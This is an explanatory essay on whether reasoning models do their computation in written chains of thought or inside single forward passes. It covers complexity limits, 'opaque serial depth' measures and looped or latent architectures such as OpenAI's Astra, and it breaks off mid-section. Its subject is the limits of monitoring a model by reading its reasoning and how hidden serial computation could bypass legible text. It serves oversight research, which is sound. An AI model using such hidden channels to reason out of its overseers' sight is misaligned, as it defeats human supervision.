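# Do reasoning models compute in their written reasoning rather than in single forward passes?

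## Forward passes, written reasoning and what it would mean for computation to move

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long stretch of working before it answers. Ordinary language models can also work step by step if a prompt asks them to. Researchers call the resulting text a chain of thought, and it is also known as generated reasoning. Reasoning models differ in that they get a further round of training, usually reinforcement learning, in which they practise on problems with checkable answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI reported that during this training its model R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, while the model's responses grew steadily longer.

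Training may have moved work from inside the network into the written reasoning. It may also have improved the network's internal workings, with the longer text partly a by-product. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to supervise a model by reading its reasoning. It matters as much to researchers who study the internals of networks, because much of what they have traced in detail comes from small models that answer immediately.

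### How a transformer produces one token

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or single digits. Nearly all current models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) give similar descriptions of how transformers work. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and each layer adds something to it. The running total at a given position in the text is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets layers affect one another by writing to it and reading from it.

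Each layer has attention heads, which carry information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. At each position, a head scores that position and all earlier ones for relevance, takes a weighted mix of information from their residual streams, and adds the result to the current position's stream. The neurons in the feed-forward part respond to patterns in the stream and add vectors to it. After the top layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A forward pass is one run through all these steps. A sampling rule then picks a token, the program appends it to the text, and the next pass begins.

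The question depends on a restriction in this design, which is that information moves up through the layers and forward through the text, but never down. A head in layer 20 reads what layer 19 left in the residual streams at its own position and earlier ones. If layer 30 computes that 7 × 8 is 56, layer 31 can use the result at that position or any later one, but layer 5 cannot use it at any position. Layer 5 can use the result only after the model writes it as a token, which the next forward pass processes from the first layer. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) start from this restriction and argue that a long enough chain of dependent steps has to go through the text.

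Each written token also carries little information from the late layers of one forward pass to the early layers of the next. A choice among 128,000 tokens carries at most 17 bits, while the residual stream of a large model has thousands of dimensions. Boman (2026) points out in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that the tokens a model writes become part of the context for later passes, but that later computation may still not use them.

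The restriction does not hold for some newer designs. In latent-reasoning models such as COCONUT, the network feeds its last internal vector straight back in as the next input without choosing a token. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a measure that separates such architectures from ordinary transformers. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the depth of the computation graph in the company's current frontier models, including its flagship Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This is a developer's claim about its own systems, but if it is right, the standard picture still roughly fits them.

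### 47 × 68, with and without working

Suppose a model gets the prompt "47 × 68 =" and must give a direct answer, with no written steps before it. The answer is 3196. If each digit is its own token, as in Alibaba's Qwen models, the model needs four forward passes to write the answer, and it must produce the 3 first.

On paper, we start with the last digit. The units column gives 7 × 8 = 56, so we write 6 and carry 5. The tens column gives 4 × 8 + 7 × 6 = 74, and adding the 5 makes 79, so we write 9 and carry 7. The hundreds column gives 4 × 6 = 24, and adding the 7 makes 31, so we write 1 and carry 3, which becomes the leading digit.

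The four passes differ in how much they have to compute. An estimate is enough for the 3, since 50 × 70 is 3500. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that two Llama 2 models confidently predicted the first digit of 592 × 392, and argues that a learned multiplication procedure is an unlikely source. The pass that produces the 1 needs the exact carry from the tens column, where the total is 79, because a total of 80 would turn the 1 into a 2. The model has to work out that carry between its bottom and top layers, without writing any of the steps. The 9 needs the tens column and the carry of 5 from the units column, and the 6 needs only 7 × 8.

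Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, saw this order of difficulty when they trained small transformers from scratch to multiply four-digit numbers directly. The models learned the outer digits first and the middle ones last. Their best model got every digit right in 89% of products with spaces between the digits and in 1% without them, plausibly because each space gives the model a position used only to predict the next digit.

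Off-the-shelf models are only moderately accurate at this. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested several small open models on all 8,100 products of two-digit numbers, with a bare prompt and a limit of ten tokens. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 40% right. Qwen3.5-2B got 66.6% right on one- and two-digit problems combined. On a test set with problems of up to three digits by four, its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average, and 92.7% of its wrong tens digits had the same parity as the correct digit. A typical wrong answer to 47 × 68 would be something like 3176 instead of 3196. Accuracy fell as the number of carries rose, and 47 × 68, which carries in three columns, is in the paper's hardest group.

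The column-by-column account describes what a correct answer requires, but a network need not work that way, and there is some evidence that it doesn't. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, a 2024 paper, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on two-digit multiplication. Afterwards the models were better at identifying partial products such as 47 × 8. But training them on partial products first did not help them learn to multiply, and the paper concludes that they do not use partial products when they answer.

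Suppose the model instead writes 47 × 60 = 2820, 47 × 8 = 376, 2820 + 376 = 3196. With one token for each digit, sign and comma, this takes 33 forward passes instead of the direct answer's four, and none of them has to multiply two two-digit numbers. Early passes copy the 47 and split 68 into 60 and 8. The passes that write 2820 need 47 × 6 and a zero, and those that write 376 need 47 × 8. For the final sum, attention heads have to retrieve the digits of 2820 and 376 from earlier in the text, and the model then has to add them with a single carry (8 + 3 = 11). The intermediate results, which the direct answer left implicit, are now tokens available to the lowest layer of every later pass.

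The forward passes still have to do some arithmetic, since the written steps don't show how the model got 376. Satariyan and colleagues also trained with written steps and reached 100% accuracy after 13,000 training steps. They did not examine that case because, they wrote, "there is nothing left to find inside the network". They did not test this claim, and the 376 example gives some reason to doubt it.

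### What the training rewards

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model attempts a problem and receives a fixed reward if an automatic check finds its final answer correct, and nothing otherwise. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI added an equally weighted format reward, which the model earned by putting its reasoning between designated tags. It did not constrain the content of the reasoning.

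For each question R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts, and the algorithm scored each one against the rest:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose four of 16 attempts at 47 × 68 end in the correct answer, 3196, and all 16 follow the required format. The format reward cancels out because it is the same for every attempt. The four correct attempts get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other twelve about −0.58, so the update makes the tokens of the four more likely and those of the twelve less likely. Each attempt has a single advantage for all its tokens, so one that wrongly wrote 47 × 8 = 386 along the way but still ended in 3196 is reinforced as much as a flawless solution. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) states this consequence in its title.

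So RLVR favours anything that raises the share of correct final answers, whether that is better arithmetic inside each forward pass or better written reasoning. We can't tell from the reward alone which of these a model has learned.

Distillation, the other common way to make a reasoning model, trains a model to imitate reasoning text that another model wrote, so every written step is a training target. DeepSeek-AI released several smaller models trained this way, and researchers can study their internals far more easily than those of the full-size original. A finding about a distilled model is therefore primarily evidence about imitation, and applying it to RLVR requires further argument.

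### Relocation, addition and replacement

"Computation moved into the text" can mean at least three things, and they predict different results.

Relocation means that a model now uses generated text for steps it once did inside a forward pass. For example, a model that used to compute the carry of 7 internally now writes down the partial products 2820 and 376 and never computes that carry.

On the view I'll call addition, each forward pass does what it did before and the text supplies further steps.

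 Whatever yields 376 when the prompt is "47 × 8 =" also yields it in the middle of a longer calculation.

Replacement is the most drastic possibility. The model stops using its old internal mechanism, or training overwrites it, and a model that could once answer 47 × 68 directly no longer can.

| Claim | Direct-answer accuracy after training | Inside the model | Effect of removing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
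| Relocation | No rise; perhaps some decline from disuse | While the model writes, internal traces of the old steps fade, and heads that fetch written results matter more | Large drop, unless the old route still works as a fallback |
| Addition | Unchanged, or slightly up if shared parts improve | The same circuits do the same work on new inputs | Return to roughly the direct-answer accuracy from before training |
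| Replacement | Clear fall | Components behind the old direct answers have changed, or disabling them no longer matters | Fall below the direct-answer accuracy from before training |

If any of the three claims is true, removing the written reasoning should hurt performance on hard problems. A removal test can therefore show that the text matters, but distinguishing relocation from addition requires examining the model's internals, and detecting replacement requires a before-and-after measure of direct answers. Different claims can also be true of different tasks or of different parts of one model.

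Showing that a step has relocated, in the strict sense, also requires evidence that the model does that step inside the forward pass when it answers directly. If it never used partial products there, then writing 47 × 60 = 2820 adds a new step rather than moving an existing one. People who speak more loosely of computation "moving" often conflate the two.

Computation can also move from written steps into the forward pass. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) analysed a model trained with implicit chain of thought, a method that gradually removes the written steps during training. The model had learned the long-range dependencies between digits that multi-digit multiplication needs, which standard training had failed to teach. So a single pass can do much less in practice than the architecture allows.

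Another problem with removing the written reasoning is that it takes away both the content of the text and the extra forward passes, so their effects can't be separated. Boman lists finer comparisons, which set a direct answer against answers given after the model's own reasoning, a correct text from outside, a minimally corrupted text, and an irrelevant text of the same length. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) tests corrupted text on multiplication by changing one written value, deleting everything after it, and letting the model continue. If 376 is changed to 386 in the example, a model that uses its written working should answer 3206. If it still answers 3196, it did not compute the answer from the changed value.

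### Four accuracies and two gains

To find out how much the text contributes and how much the training contributes, one needs four measurements on the same problems.

| | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | D₀ | W₀ |
| After training | D₁ | W₁ |

The two gains are then:

gain from training = W₁ − W₀

gain from writing = W₁ − D₁

A large gain from writing does not show that training moved anything, because the gap may have been there all along. The telling quantity is how much the gap grew, (W₁ − D₁) − (W₀ − D₀), which equals (W₁ − W₀) − (D₁ − D₀). Take some invented figures for two-digit products: D₀ = 40%, W₀ = 85%, W₁ = 97%. If D₁ is still 40%, training added 12 points, all of them dependent on writing, and most of the 57-point gain from writing predates it. If D₁ is 25%, something like replacement has happened. If D₁ is 55%, single passes got better, and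 the claim that computation moved into the text looks weak for this task. (Scores near 100% squeeze differences, so the subtraction needs problems of middling difficulty.)

The baseline for the gain from training should be W₀, the base model prompted to reason. Comparing the trained model with a base model that answers directly gives W₁ − D₀ = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₀ − D₀), which counts the gain from prompting alone, W₀ − D₀, as part of the gain from training. DeepSeek-AI's figures for R1-Zero avoid this mistake because the template asked for reasoning first from the start of training, so the rise from 15.6% to 77.9% compares W₁ with W₀. But the figures include no scores for direct answers, so they cannot show whether any computation moved.

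How well a base model reasons depends on how it is prompted. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) finds that a short opening can get base models to reason, and that effective openings improve accuracy by more than extra length explains. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites work in which a cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the reinforcement-learning gain for Qwen3, along with evidence that base models already backtrack and verify. A poorly chosen prompt will therefore understate W₀ and overstate the gain from training.

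*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. RLVR-trained models do better when k is small, but their base models catch up and then overtake them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This suggests that a good part of W₁ − W₀ is a higher chance of producing on the first try a solution that the base model would have reached eventually. However, some of the base models' gains may come from lucky guesses, which are more likely over hundreds of attempts.

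The direct-answer cells are hard to measure because many reasoning models have a thinking-off mode that suppresses the separate reasoning block but still lets the model write steps in its visible answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* uses a stricter direct-answer prompt that forbids any preamble, explanation or reasoning. The paper also trains models with RLVR under that prompt, which adds a useful fifth measurement of how far the same kind of reward can improve answers when the model has no text to work in. A low D₁ could also mean that a model has had too little recent training in answering directly, because it always reasoned first during training. Brief training on direct answers would show whether it still has the ability.

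### Circuits found in a single pass

A circuit is a set of attention heads, neurons or features inside a model that researchers have shown to produce a particular behaviour, usually by intervening on them. Satariyan and colleagues ran pairs of multiplications that had the same column sum for a digit but different incoming carries, then copied the internal vector at one position from one run into the other. When they did this at the position just before the digit, the answer switched to the one implied by the transplanted carry in 46% of cases after the third of the model's six layers, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. In 47 × 68, the equivalent would be replacing the carry of 7 into the hundreds column with a 6, which would change that digit from 1 to 0. The experiment locates the carry but doesn't identify the heads that compute it, so it reveals part of a circuit at best.

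Work of this kind favours small models because they are easier to analyse. Elhage and colleagues began with transformers of at most two layers and no feed-forward parts, hoping to find patterns that would apply to larger models. They found induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, and they expected the concept to stay at least partly relevant in much larger models. The argument for using single-pass circuits to predict what stronger models do is that such patterns may carry over, since large models contain the same kinds of parts and a reasoning model produces each token of its written reasoning with an ordinary forward pass.

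The prediction is most likely to hold if addition is true, because the old circuits still work inside each written step. Under relocation they may survive but go unused while the model writes, and under replacement they no longer exist. Model size and training data raise a separate difficulty. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of how language models carry out multi-step reasoning, that reliance on toy models and synthetic data limits how far such findings generalise. For example, Satariyan and colleagues found an explicit carry in a small model trained only on multiplication, whereas the earlier studies they cite found that large pretrained models do arithmetic with a collection of rough heuristics.

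## What complexity theory says a single pass cannot do

A transformer with 60 layers applies all 60 to every token, however hard the next token is to predict. Complexity theorists have studied which problems a model cannot solve in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and how much it helps to write down intermediate results.

In a shell game with five cups, one ball and a written list of swaps, someone who follows the ball needs one step per swap, and each step depends on the one before. A team could be faster if one member worked out the combined effect of swaps 1 and 2 while another did swaps 3 and 4, and so on down the list. They would then merge the results in pairs until a single rearrangement was left. For 1,000 swaps, the whole process takes ten rounds. The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of operations in which each needs the previous result,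 so the team has cut it from 1,000 to about ten.

### A fixed number of layers

The theorems use Boolean circuits, networks of gates that each compute a simple logical function, such as AND. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. If each gate has its own processor, the running time is proportional to the depth, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, so depth is a natural measure of how serial a problem is.

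In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the class uniform TC0, as Tang and Lu recount in *Turbo Connection* (2026). Boolean circuits can solve these problems with constant depth and at most polynomial size as the input grows. Their gates may have any number of inputs and may include threshold gates, which check whether enough of their inputs are 1. "Uniform" means that a simple procedure can construct the circuit for each input length. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the model have a precision of about log n bits for an input of n tokens. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that constant precision tightens the limit to AC0, whose circuits have no threshold gates and cannot compute whether a string contains an odd number of 1s.

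Complexity theorists believe that the shell game lies outside TC0. If so, any given transformer that has to answer directly will fail on some sufficiently long lists of swaps. Tang and Lu write that if some polynomial-time problems need more than logarithmic memory, which is a standard conjecture, such a transformer also cannot solve systems of linear equations or recognise arbitrary context-free grammars. They also cite a 2023 paper by Feng and colleagues showing that transformers of bounded depth cannot do certain basic mathematical tasks unless the model grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add planning in Markov decision processes, where an agent chooses a series of actions with partly random results. If widely believed conjectures hold, no Boolean circuit of logarithmic depth and reasonable size can do this.

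These results all describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and they rest on unproven conjectures. They also concern the worst case, so a model could fail on some long lists of swaps and still do well on most.

The theorem can matter little in practice, as the shell game shows. Merging 100,000 swaps in pairs takes 17 rounds. If a layer could do one round, a 60-layer model would have more than enough layers for any list that fits in its context. The theorem is still true, but it has no bearing on lists of that length. It is more relevant to planning, where nobody knows a shortcut like merging in pairs.

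### What written steps add

A model that can write out its reasoning can record which cup holds the ball after each swap. Each forward pass then only has to find the last recorded cup, look up the next swap and apply it.

How much writing out steps helps depends on how many steps the model may write. In a second paper, from 2024, Merrill and Sabharwal found that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length adds little. A number proportional to the length itself lets a transformer, with a small change to how it normalises its vectors, solve any problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve in one reading of the input, including the shell game. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time.

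Li and colleagues showed that a transformer of constant depth and constant precision can, in T written steps, compute anything that a Boolean circuit with T gates can, provided the length of its internal vectors grows with the logarithm of the input length. The model writes the value of one gate per token. To get the next value, it fetches that gate's inputs from the text and applies the gate's function, which is a shallow computation. The number of tokens depends on the circuit's size, not its depth, so written steps suit serial work better than parallel work. A wide, shallow circuit with a million gates would take a million tokens, even though many of those gates could be computed at once.

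These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training will find them. Training may also fail to find the weights for problems a single pass could solve in principle. Boolean circuits of constant depth with threshold gates can multiply numbers of any length, even though long multiplication looks serial because carries move from right to left. So the theorems don't explain why models are poor at answering problems like 47 × 68 directly. The multiplication model from the previous section, which learned to do without its written steps, had the same kind of fixed depth as the models that failed, so depth can't explain their failure.

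Tang and Lu fine-tuned Qwen-3-1.7B to say, with no written steps, whether a string of up to 70 digits contains an odd number of 1s. It got 53.78% right, barely better than guessing. They then added connections that carry the internal state from higher layers at one token to lower layers at the next, and accuracy rose to 100%. They take this as strong evidence that depth limits reasoning, but the unmodified model probably had enough depth and failed to learn how to use it. Combining 70 digits in pairs takes only seven rounds, and a threshold circuit of constant depth can solve the problem at any length. The new connections let the model keep a running tally, which may be easier to learn.

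### Opaque serial depth

These complexity results don't give a figure for any particular model, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a measure called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an intermediate step that people can interpret.

To define it, they describe a neural network as a network of gates that work on numbers instead of bits. A gate may combine two numbers by an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger, or it may apply a function to one number. Many gate networks compute the same function f, and the depth of f is the longest path in the shallowest of them:

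depth(f) = minimum over gate networks C that compute f of (length of the longest path in C)

A function counts as shallow only if a shallow gate network can compute it and the network's size is polynomial in the number of the model's parameters. Without this size limit, any function would count as shallow, because a huge lookup table could store the right output for every possible input.

Next, we mark certain nodes in the whole computation as interpretable. In an ordinary transformer, these are the input tokens and the tokens the model writes. Each interpretable node is a function of the interpretable nodes before it, and the opaque serial depth is the largest depth among these functions. For an ordinary transformer, this is the depth of one forward pass at the longest context.

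The example network has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Its neurons use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU. The multiplications all happen at once, so the depth is 1 + 1 = 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights (1), adds the four products (2) and applies ReLU (1), which makes 4. The sum has depth 2 because a gate adds only two numbers at a time: two additions happen side by side, and a third joins their results.
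- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them (2), which makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. In general, a sum of n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up, and such sums account for most of a large model's depth.

Finding the shallowest gate network for a real model is infeasible, but the depth of any gate network that computes the same function is an upper bound on the minimum. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models and wrote a program that finds somewhat looser ones in seconds. T is the number of tokens in the context.

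| Model | Bound by hand | At maximum context | Program's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The 27B model has 27 times as many parameters as the 1B model but only about 2.6 times the depth.

Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, count in a slightly different way. Their gates may compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a gate network may have up to 10²⁶ of them. For each layer of a standard transformer they add up the depths of the main sums: three over the width d of the residual stream, one over the dimension of an attention head, one over the width of the feed-forward part and one over the S tokens in the context, plus 8 for everything else.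 If the head dimension is 128 and the feed-forward part is four times as wide as the residual stream, a model with L layers has

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The 17 is made up of 7 for the attention head, 2 for the extra width of the feed-forward part, and the 8.

Take a model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 2¹⁷ tokens, or 131,072. Then log₂ d is 12 and log₂ S is 17, so

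depth ≈ 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 82 = 4,920

Doubling the context length raises log₂ S from 17 to 18, which adds 60 to the opaque serial depth of 4,920, an increase of 1.2%. If the model instead writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning within the original context, a chain of dependent operations can run through all 10,000 forward passes, for a total of about 49 million operations. The opaque serial depth stays at 4,920 because the chain passes through a readable token after every forward pass.

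Both numbers are upper bounds. Measurements of layer behavior suggest that a trained model may use much less than the full depth of a pass. It may also write 10,000 tokens without doing a long chain of computation in which each step depends on the last. The bounds also depend on the rules for counting. For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954, less than half of the 4,490 in the table, because their gates can do more at once. We can compare models under one set of rules, but we can't infer from a figure like 4,920 how many steps of reasoning fit into a pass.

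### Filler tokens

The same formula applies when a model gets filler tokens, such as a long row of dots, in place of reasoning. Each dot gives the model another position at which all 60 layers compute. But the next token is a dot whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry a result back to layer 1, and the longest chain of sequential steps still has to fit within a single pass through the layers.

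For our 60-layer model with a 1,000-token prompt, the formula gives 4,500. Adding 10,000 dots raises this to 4,740, only because some sums now have more terms. Adding a polynomial number of filler tokens doesn't take a transformer out of TC0 either, because the padded input still has polynomial length.

The dots do add room for parallel work. If the task is to find two numbers in a long list that add up to 100, different positions can check different pairs. In the shell game, they could hold the merged pairs of swaps if the model had learned that method. They don't help a model that follows the ball one swap at a time. Experiments with filler tokens are therefore a useful control. If a model does as well with dots as with its own reasoning, it did not need the content of that reasoning to extend a serial chain.

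### How deep current models are

By Sheffield and colleagues' count, no open model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth of more than 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Across open models, depth rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. If developers keep increasing training compute fivefold a year and split it between parameters and data in the usual way, depth would grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Developers have instead lengthened the chains of computation by having models reason for longer.

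Two recent open models are deeper than the trend. Kimi-K3 is deeper because it uses a form of attention that updates a running state from token to token, which Sheffield and colleagues find somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure comes largely from a normalisation step that repeats many times in every layer but handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their measure, since such a step can hardly do any reasoning. So even when depth is counted the same way for every model, more depth doesn't always mean more capacity for hidden reasoning.

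Outsiders know little about closed models beyond what the companies disclose. In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra with looped layers, which the model runs several times before it produces a token. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*). In the same exchange, the chief scientist said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

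OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so Astra's actual depth can't be worked out from the ratio in the statement. The statement also doesn't compare Astra with the models just before it. Sheffield and colleagues think those may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. Depth has been doubling every three to four years, so that would be a big increase, though small compared with what some other designs would allow.

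### Designs that let long chains bypass the text

The argument that long serial work must go through the text depends on only the chosen token passing from the top of the network back to the bottom. Several designs remove or relax this restriction.

Looping layers lets a model do more sequential computation in a single pass. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on Astra, describes a four-layer network whose second and third layers run three times. A token passes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the network is as deep as an ordinary one with eight layers. As long as the number of loops is small and fixed, a looped model is like a deeper standard model. It can compute more between tokens but still needs the text for anything longer. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an online analysis, makes this point by comparing a 32-layer model looped twice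 with a 64-layer model.

The difference is that a developer can change the number of loops later. The same analysis quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the Redwood formula, objecting that OpenAI's statement would be true even if Astra's number of loops were adjustable and currently set low. This worry is realistic in principle, because the experimental looped model Huginn trained with up to 32 loops and then ran with 64. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether more loops would improve Astra.

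Latent reasoning breaks the rule outright. COCONUT, which feeds its last internal vector back in, goes through a full forward pass at every step with no token in between. Sheffield and colleagues therefore multiply the depth of one pass by the number of latent steps. (If people learned to read the vectors, the steps would count as interpretable and the figure would fall again. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that possibility open.)

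The model in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) still writes text, but each pass also receives the top layer's vector from the previous pass, combined with the token just chosen. Wang, Cai and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens, and these matched or came close to standard transformers trained on about 1.5 times as many. The models also tended to write shorter reasoning, at least when the prompt didn't impose an outside template. Some of the work may have moved from the text into the extra channel, although shorter reasoning can have other causes. Tang and Lu's downward connections have a similar effect. In a network with L layers and k tokens, linking the top layer to the bottom one lengthens the longest path from L to kL.

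Applied to the 60-layer model from before, these designs give very different ceilings:

| Design | What the model feeds back | Longest chain outside readable text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | The chosen token | 4,920 |
| Whole stack looped four times | The internal state, before each token | About 20,000 |
| Latent reasoning, 1,000 steps | The last internal vector, in place of a token | About 4.9 million |
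| Full-bandwidth transformer, 10,000 tokens | The last internal vector, along with the token | About 49 million |

In the last row, the model can perform as many serial steps outside the text as a standard transformer can by writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning. A reader would still see 10,000 tokens of reasoning, but the model would no longer need them for serial work.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) claims that looped computation on internal vectors is strictly more expressive than computation in language. Its proof puts the entire input in a single position, where the feed-forward part does all the computing, a setup the paper acknowledges may look unlike a standard transformer. A polynomial number of written steps is already enough to solve every polynomial-time problem, so the advantage of looping is presumably that it needs fewer steps.

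A more basic doubt, for ordinary transformers as much as looped ones, is whether a limit on depth rules out much. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, asked specialists in circuit complexity how useful such a limit is. So far, he reported, they agree that the limit must be very low to be of much use, and he called a limit in the hundreds a fake bound. That analysis assumes he meant hundreds of layers, and large current models have about a hundred. If he is right, a great deal of serial reasoning may already fit in a single pass. The theorems would still guarantee that some problems are too long for a single pass, but those may not be the problems people are worried about.

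A low opaque depth also doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues count written tokens as interpretable if the model first learned to produce them by imitating human text and nobody has since changed the kind of data they represent. The tokens still count if reinforcement learning later makes the reasoning incoherent. This definition lets a developer calculate the depth before training starts, but the figure describes the design and doesn't measure how readable a particular model's reasoning is.

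### Writing can help without adding depth

Getting more answers right after writing first does not by itself show that a problem was too serial for one pass. In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) offer an explanation that does not involve depth. They treat answering as a choice among N possible answers, and argue that the probability of error grows in proportion to N^(2/d), where d is the number of independent ways in which the prompts vary. A chain of n written steps replaces one large choice with n small ones. If each step has m options, so that mⁿ = N, the error is at most proportional to n × m^(2/d).

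Suppose a task has 10,000 possible answers and d is 4. A direct answer then has an error proportional to √10,000 = 100. On the same scale, four written steps with ten options each have an error of at most 4 × √10, or about 12.6, which is roughly an eighth as much. With only 16 possible answers, the direct answer has the smaller error: √16 = 4, compared with 4 × √2, or about 5.7, for four steps with two options each. On this account, written reasoning reduces error when there are many possible answers and increases it when there are few, and beyond a certain length, more reasoning increases error.

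The account also fits measurements of Qwen3-32B by Nadgir and colleagues. The model was much less uncertain about each next token of a worked solution to a school mathematics problem than about the answer when it had to answer immediately. But a long chain broken into short pieces would produce the same result, so this measurement can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Some problems have few possible answers but require long chains of steps. Deciding whether a binary string has an odd number of 1s has only two possible answers, so the formula predicts that answering directly should be easy, yet Tang and Lu's unmodified model did hardly better than chance. The formula assumes that similar prompts mostly share an answer, but here changing any single digit reverses the answer. A running record in the text is most useful on tasks like this, where every step affects the final result,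 even when the model has enough layers in theory to do without it.

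## Comparing model internals before and after reasoning training

The depth figures above are upper limits set by a model's architecture, so training can't change them, but it can change how a model uses its layers. To see whether it did, researchers compare a base model with the reasoning model trained from it. They have counted the layers that do substantial work, the weights that changed and the attention heads that matter, and they have tried to make base models reason by altering their internal activations. The results are easier to reconcile if we separate distilled models from those trained by reinforcement learning, because the two kinds of training seem to change models in different ways.

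### How many layers do the work

Each layer adds a vector to the residual stream. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the cosine similarity between that vector and what the stream already holds, mainly for Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. They interpret a value near 0 as the layer writing something new, a negative value as erasing what is already there, and a positive value as strengthening it. Apart from the first few layers, the first half of the network mostly erased. The sign flipped quite abruptly around the middle, and the later layers mostly strengthened.

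They also skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the rest of the computation changed. Skipping a layer in the second half damaged the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did, but it hardly affected anything the model computed at later tokens. So the lower half seems to produce most of the results that later positions can reuse, while the upper half seems to refine the choice of the next token, and effective depth is the layer where the model shifts from one to the other.

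If a model worked through the carries of 47 × 68 one after another in a single pass, it would have to compute the later carries in deeper layers, because they depend on the earlier ones. Csordás and colleagues looked for this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B on a basic arithmetic problem and did not find it. Every token of the problem stayed relevant until about the middle of the network, whichever step it belonged to. Harder problems from the MATH benchmark did not draw on deeper layers than easy ones either.

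The cosine measure is crude, as they acknowledge. Models probably store many features in overlapping directions, so a right angle doesn't reliably mean that a feature is new. If a layer erases one feature and writes another in the same step, the measure misses the new one.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned these observations into measures of effective depth and applied them to reasoning models. They compared Qwen2.5 base models of four sizes with the versions that DeepSeek-AI had trained to imitate R1's reasoning. Their first measure defines effective depth as the layer where the average cosine similarity changes from negative to positive.

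The other two definitions use the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the network stopped there. One takes the layer where the KL divergence between this early prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. The other definition takes the layer where the overlap between the early prediction's top five tokens and the final top five first exceeds 0.3.

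On GSM8K they got these layers, with the base model first and the distilled model second:

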